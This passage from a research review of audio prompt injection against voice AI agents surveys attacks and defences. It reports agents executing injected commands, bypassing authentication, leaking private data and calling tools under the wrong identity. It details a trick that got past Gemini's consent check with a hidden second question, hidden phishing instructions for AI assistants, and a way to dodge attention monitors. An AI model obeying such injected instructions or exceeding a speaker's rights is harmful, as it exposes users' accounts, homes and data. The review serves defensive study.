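The attack also worked on Voxtral-Small, which shares an audio encoder with the smaller model that the team used to compute the signals but has a different and much larger language model. It worked much less well when it had to reproduce an exact web link.

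These rates overstate how often a new clip would succeed, because the team selected clips that had already succeeded on the local model. However, an attacker could improve their odds by selecting clips the same way.

Chen and colleagues call their targets commercial voice agents, but "commercial models with tools attached" would be more accurate. The attack did have to work on the companies' own servers, and the researchers did not know exactly how those servers presented the tools to the model. But the researchers defined the tools themselves and uploaded the audio directly. A finished assistant would add a microphone or a media player, the permissions of a real account, and perhaps a confirmation screen before it sent an email, any of which might stop the attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test integrated platforms or devices.

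### Callers who attack service agents

An attacker on a company's phone line needs no hidden sound. *Aegis*, by Li and colleagues, tested seven models in 250 simulated conversations each, of up to ten turns. The attacker is the caller rather than a third party, but the results are still useful here because the agents handled account records, money transfers and password resets.

When agents could read customer records directly, callers bypassed authentication in 9–18% of attempts and extracted private data in 14–28%. The intermediate layer stopped both but did much less to stop callers from exceeding their privileges. With the layer in place, all five closed models accepted false policies more often. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 4.8% of attempts to 8.4%.

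The highest rates, 45–71% even with the intermediate layer, were for wasting the agent's time and resources. The set-up may partly explain this, because the bank agent was instructed never to refuse to help a customer, even though the test measured whether it would refuse. It was also instructed to follow policy strictly, and a hostile caller could exploit the conflict between the two instructions. However, human callers got past authentication more often than the automated attacker did, so the authentication bypass rates may be too low.

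### When the user says yes

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a report by the security company SafeBreach, describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant, a finished consumer product, that used malicious instructions in text rather than audio. The attacker hid the instructions in a message sent through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or a similar service, and they entered the conversation when the user asked Gemini to read out notifications.

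Google had already blocked an earlier trick in which planted text told Gemini to act when the user later said something harmless, such as "thanks". Through trial and error, SafeBreach inferred that a new check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. The attack therefore made Gemini produce two questions. The first was a request for permission, either in a language the user did not speak or inside a link that Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. The second was a harmless question in the user's own language. When the user answered "yes" to the second, the system took it as consent to the first.

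In demonstrations, this attack opened a window in a smart home and saved a false name to Gemini's long-term memory. Wang and colleagues' formula would not flag it, and a voice match would have passed, because the right person was speaking to the right assistant. The system was wrong about what she had agreed to. A confirmation question often stopped Voxtral-Mini from emailing a calendar to an attacker, but this case makes that safeguard less reassuring, because it protects the user only if she hears the same question that the system records.

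SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had mitigated the attacks by improving its content classifier, which screens material for malicious instructions. The wider problem remains. Writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) said that indirect injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then set aside.

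### Newer models and real attackers

None of these experiments tested a model released in the second half of 2026. The newest prominent target was a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, and several results come from Qwen2-Audio or GPT-4o, which date from 2024. Newer models may be better at telling a user from a bystander, but they may also be better at understanding a bystander's whisper, so the older results could overstate or understate how well these attacks work on them.

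The experiments also do not show that criminals use audio injection, because researchers staged every attack. The 2017 Burger King advertisement did set off assistants in strangers' homes, but it was a publicity stunt. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the Gemini notification attack outside the research.

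Text injection has gone further and been used in a phishing campaign. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email that carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its other examples included an invoice with instructions to add a fake request to change a supplier's payment details.

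Text attacks would understandably come first, because a criminal who already sends phishing emails can add a hidden paragraph to all of them at almost no cost, whereas a sound played in a room reaches only the devices nearby. A poisoned video or podcast could spread as widely as an email, but a perturbation hidden in it would have to survive the platform's compression and work on whichever model each listener used. Investigators would also find audio attacks harder to detect because, as Ling and colleagues note, spoken interactions typically leave the user no visible record before the system acts.

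## Trials of defences

To protect a voice assistant from audio prompt injection, a developer could warn the model about injected instructions, check the audio for tampering, filter out every voice except the user's, train the model to recognise who is addressing it, or restrict what it can do with the user's accounts, such as email. Researchers have rarely tested these defences against the same attacks, so their success rates are hard to compare.

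### Warnings and self-checks

A warning in the prompt is easy to add because it requires no change to the model or the microphone. Chen and colleagues gave Voxtral-Mini a prompt that warned of injection and included examples of clean and injected inputs, then submitted recordings containing AudioHijack's hidden signals. Except in attacks aimed at false refusals or phishing links, the success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points. The researchers had computed the signals against the model without the warning, so the warning might have even less effect on an attacker who expected it.

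In another defence, the model reviewed its own reply and flagged any mismatch with the user's original instruction. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless clips. It worked better on openly malicious replies but almost never caught a false refusal or a claim to hear nothing, because both look like ordinary failures to help.

A false positive rate of 4% may sound acceptable, but most clips are harmless. As an illustration, suppose one clip in 1,000 is malicious. (Nobody has measured the real share.) The proportion of alarms that are real is then

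$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.28}{0.001 \times 0.28 + 0.999 \times 0.04} \approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7%. Out of 100,000 clips, the review would catch 28 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 3,996 harmless ones. A service that blocked every flagged clip would turn away about 143 harmless clips for each attack it stopped, and 72 attacks would still get through.

*Piggybacking on Perception* tested two other prompt-based defences against spoken instructions that overlap with the user's request. The defences somewhat reduced attack success on Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The paper argues that prompts offer only limited protection because they take effect after the model has received the two voices mixed together.

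### Traces in the sound and in the model

Adversarial perturbations are often brittle, so a small change to the audio may disrupt a malicious clip more than a harmless one. Chen and colleagues tested this by masking some of the audio and measuring how far the model's predictions moved:

$$D = \mathrm{KL}(x \parallel m(x)) + \mathrm{KL}(m(x) \parallel x)$$

Here $x$ is the model's prediction from the full audio, $m(x)$ is its prediction after masking, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious clip above a random harmless one, was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much audio the team masked. Guessing would score 0.5. With the threshold set to make the rates of misses and false alarms equal, both were between 21% and 36%, which is too high for a service that handles mostly harmless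 audio.

Distorting the whole signal worked even less well. The team adapted WaveGuard, an older defence for speech recognisers, which filters, resamples or otherwise degrades a recording and checks whether the output changes. All four distortions gave an AUC below 0.6, perhaps because they fail to remove a signal that resembles room echo. The test may also understate WaveGuard's performance. WaveGuard normally compares transcripts, but an audio LLM doesn't always produce one, so the team compared the model's predictions instead, and these were unstable. Ordinary compression isn't a dependable filter either, since Wang and colleagues report that attackers can design perturbations to survive it.

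Attention monitoring, which detects the shift in attention that AudioHijack relies on, did much better. For each reply, the detector subtracts the attention on the user's request from the attention on the audio, across all the model's layers. A simple classifier then separates normal patterns from suspicious ones. It caught 93% of attacks (recall of 0.93), and 98% of its alarms were real (precision of 0.98).

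Precision depends on the share of malicious clips in the test. If half were malicious, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.9%. At that rate, if only one clip in 1,000 were malicious, about 5% of alarms would be real, or about 20 false alarms for each real one. This is still several times better than the self-review.

The team then considered an attacker who knows about the monitor and steers attention less strongly. The monitor's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 points. If, for example, the original attack works 90% of the time and the weaker one 80%, and evading the monitor is independent of success, the share of attempts that both work and go unnoticed rises from about 6% to 25%.

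Attention monitoring also needs access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't install the monitor, so the model's provider would have to. The classifier learned to detect AudioHijack, and an instruction spoken in an ordinary voice, such as Ben's request for the slides, might produce no unusual attention pattern.

The best defences against ultrasonic commands may be in the hardware. Wang and colleagues describe EarArray, which compares how strongly a sound reaches several microphones, and MicGuard, which looks for remnants of the inaudible carrier. Such detectors depend on the device and the type of attack, and researchers have mostly tested them on older speech systems rather than on audio LLMs.

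### Separating the speakers

*Piggybacking on Perception* proposes a defence called CADV, short for Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice. It splits the incoming sound into a dominant track, presumably the user, and a weaker second track, then checks three things about the second track:

- whether it is loud enough to be more than residue from the separation
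- whether it comes from a different speaker, judged by comparing numerical fingerprints of the two voices
- whether its transcript contains a meaningful instruction, as opposed to laughter or an interjection

CADV blocks the input only if the second track meets all three conditions. The voice comparison threshold varies with loudness because fingerprints of quiet speech are less reliable.

| Attack | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
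|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier | 82% | 34% |
| Pulsed sound | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| High-frequency sound | 71% | 2% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Noise texture | 49% | 6% |
| Altered speed | 42% | 20% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33% | 2% |
| Inverted spectrum | 8% | 1% |
| Whisper | 6% | 1% |

Average success across the ten attacks fell from 49% to 14%. The ultrasonic carrier remained the most successful attack, even though the team lists it among those that CADV detects especially well. The test favoured the defence in one respect, because the team generated the user's speech and the attacker's speech separately with synthetic voices. The team acknowledges that CADV's speaker check would be weaker against a recording or a good clone of the user's own voice.

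CADV's false positive rate depends heavily on the setting. The team mixed 200 harmless requests with each of six kinds of recorded background noise. CADV wrongly flagged none in a station, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus, 1.5% in a park, 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. It would therefore block about a third of harmless requests made during such a meeting. The team suggests asking the user to confirm in such cases, but accepts that this would make the assistant less convenient to use.

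CADV suits a live microphone, where the assistant has one user to serve, but it would make little sense for Ana's uploaded recording, because she wants a summary of what the other voices say.

Another approach removes other voices from the audio instead of blocking the input. *VoxLock* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes an open model that isolates a caller's voice using a three-second sample from the call itself. In about 85 minutes of audio during which only background speakers were talking, a speech recogniser picked up 5,674 words without VoxLock and 9 with it. On 400 meeting excerpts that Siddiqui had set aside before running any model, VoxLock reduced the word error rate from 43% to 10.6%.

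The filter raised the error rate from 3.8% to 5.4% in phone calls with almost no background speech. Live processing used 77% of one processor thread in the configuration Siddiqui highlights, and switching to isolation took another two to five seconds of computing.

Siddiqui did not test VoxLock against attacks. It could plausibly keep a bystander's command out of a transcript, but it passes all audio through until it has received three seconds of speech, and it treats the loudest early talker as the caller. If somebody else dominates the opening seconds, VoxLock keeps that person's voice instead, so an attacker who could speak first might get the caller filtered out.

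### Learning when to act

A voice agent might not need a separate filter if the model itself could tell whether a command was meant for it. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) introduces VGBench, a benchmark that tests this ability. In its 400 speaker-switch cases, a user starts a session and a command follows. The model should call a tool if the user speaks the command nearby, but do nothing if a bystander speaks the same words from further away after a pause.

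The six audio LLMs tested without special training each withheld action on at most 14% of the bystanders' commands. Kimi-Audio, which reached 14%, chose the right tool for only 53% of the user's own commands, so it may have withheld action on some of the bystanders' commands because it couldn't process them. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands and withheld action on 1% of the bystanders'. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, withheld action on 7%. These models could interpret the commands well enough, but they rarely responded differently when the speaker changed.

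The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on examples from the benchmark and from a separate dataset for wearable assistants. The resulting model, VoxGate, withheld action on 73 of 80 new bystander commands (91.3%), compared with none for the original model. It still chose the correct tool for every nearby command from the user.

However, the bystander in these cases differs from the user in distance as well as voice. A model could score well by ignoring distant speech without learning anything about who is speaking. To separate the cues, the team varied them one at a time, keeping the pause before the command the same:

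| Speaker and distance | VoxGate withheld action |
|---|---|
| User, near | 1% |
| User, far | 60% |
| Bystander, near | 50% |
| Bystander, far | 91% |

VoxGate had learned to distinguish speakers to some extent, since changing only the speaker raised its refusal rate from 1% to 50%. But it still acted on half the commands from a nearby bystander, and on 65% when there was no pause. Protection against an attacker at the next café table would therefore be much weaker than the 91.3% suggests. The benchmark treats the user's own distant commands as unauthorised, so it counts the 60% refusal rate for them as correct behaviour, though a user calling to an assistant from across a kitchen might consider those refusals errors.

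Retraining VoxGate on examples balanced for distance and pauses made it rely more on the voice. The retrained model withheld action on 66% of nearby bystander commands without a pause and 82.5% with one, but its accuracy on a separate test of tool use fell from 90% to 83%. The results also depended on the acoustics. In another set of recordings, which placed the user's earlier speech and the command in the same simulated room, the original VoxGate withheld action on 19% of nearby bystander commands and the retrained version on 69–85%.

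The bystanders in Zhang and colleagues' tests of VoxGate all spoke plainly, and the speaker-switch cases used eight synthetic voices. The tests did not include disguised commands or computed perturbations, so VoxGate's resistance to a determined attacker is unknown.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on 14 speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. In the "ignore" cases, harmless synthetic speech interrupted the user's turn, sometimes from a stranger in the background and sometimes from the user briefly addressing another person. The median model stayed silent in 75.4% of these cases, compared with 94.0% when the user paused or kept talking.

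A model can stay silent when it hears irrelevant speech and still include that speech in a later reply. GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent 93.5% of the time, but its later reply left out the irrelevant speech in only 73.8% of those cases, so it passed both parts about 69% of the time. The test involved no tools or attacks, but background speech that affects a reply could presumably also affect a tool call.

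### Limiting what a command can do

Another group of defences limits the damage when a model fails to recognise an attack by controlling which instructions can lead to actions. Wang and colleagues describe several. StruQ tracks where each instruction came from and trains the model to keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data. Task Shield checks whether each tool call serves the user's task. CaMeL works out the permitted steps from the user's request, so material the agent reads later cannot add new ones. MiniScope grants only the permissions the current task requires.

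If Ana types "summarise this meeting", Task Shield should reject an email to the team because a summary doesn't require one. Under CaMeL, Ben's remark could change the summary but not add an email to the plan. The protection weakens if Ana asks her assistant to carry out the meeting's action items, because sending the slides could then be part of her task.

The original tests of StruQ, Task Shield, CaMeL and MiniScope used text agents. Wang and colleagues find that controls on agents' actions rarely take account of who spoke or who they were speaking to. This matters most with a live microphone. If the system mistakes an attacker's sentence for the user's request, CaMeL would build its plan around the attack.

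*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), which also concerns agents in general rather than voice, describes a system that derives short-lived permissions from the user's request, hides tools that the request does not justify, and checks the content of each call before it runs. It also separates permission to draft from permission to execute, so Ana's assistant could prepare Ben's email without being able to send it.

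A voice agent can enforce different permissions for different people only if it can reliably tell them apart. In *μ-Bench*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of two to seven people sharing a voice agent, and gave four commercial agents tools that trusted whatever identity the agent declared. Depending on the agent, between 22% and 72% of sessions included at least one tool call under the wrong identity or beyond the speaker's rights. In a restaurant scenario, a simulated speaker named Cameron, who had no permission to use any tool, asked for the size of the party. Gemini 3.8 Live looked it up twice under the identity of Avery, who did have permission. Nobody was attacking the system, and the answer was harmless, but a hostile guest could exploit the same mistake.

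Correctly identifying a speaker doesn't settle what that person is allowed to do. *MSI-Bench* (2026) includes cases where one person asks for an action that another person controls. Depending on what the second person has said, the agent should carry out exactly what they approved, refuse, or check with them. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation of speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. An agent can easily revise a guess about what it heard but may be unable to recall an email, so it needs authorisation before it executes a request.

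A good voice clone passes speaker matching, which checks whether a command sounds like the user. Limits on what an assistant can do still apply, because they don't depend on the voice. If an email tool can write only to Ana's existing contacts, for example, even a perfect clone of her voice can't make it send her calendar to a stranger. The attacker can still do anything the tool allows, such as sending an embarrassing message to her manager. An attacker who can first add a contact can also get around the limit.

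Li and colleagues came closest to testing such limits on voice agents. In their simulated service calls, the intermediate layer protected customer records better than it stopped callers from exceeding their privileges. None of the audio injection studies discussed here measured how much damage a hijacked agent could still do with narrower permissions.

Asking the user to confirm an action stopped many of the calendar thefts on Voxtral-Mini, but in SafeBreach's attack on Gemini the system recorded the user's "yes" as the answer to a different question. An attacker who can inject a spoken command may also be able to inject a spoken "yes", since both arrive through the same microphone. A confirmation screen showing the recipient and the attachment would avoid this, but the user would have to look at it, and they may be using voice because they are driving.
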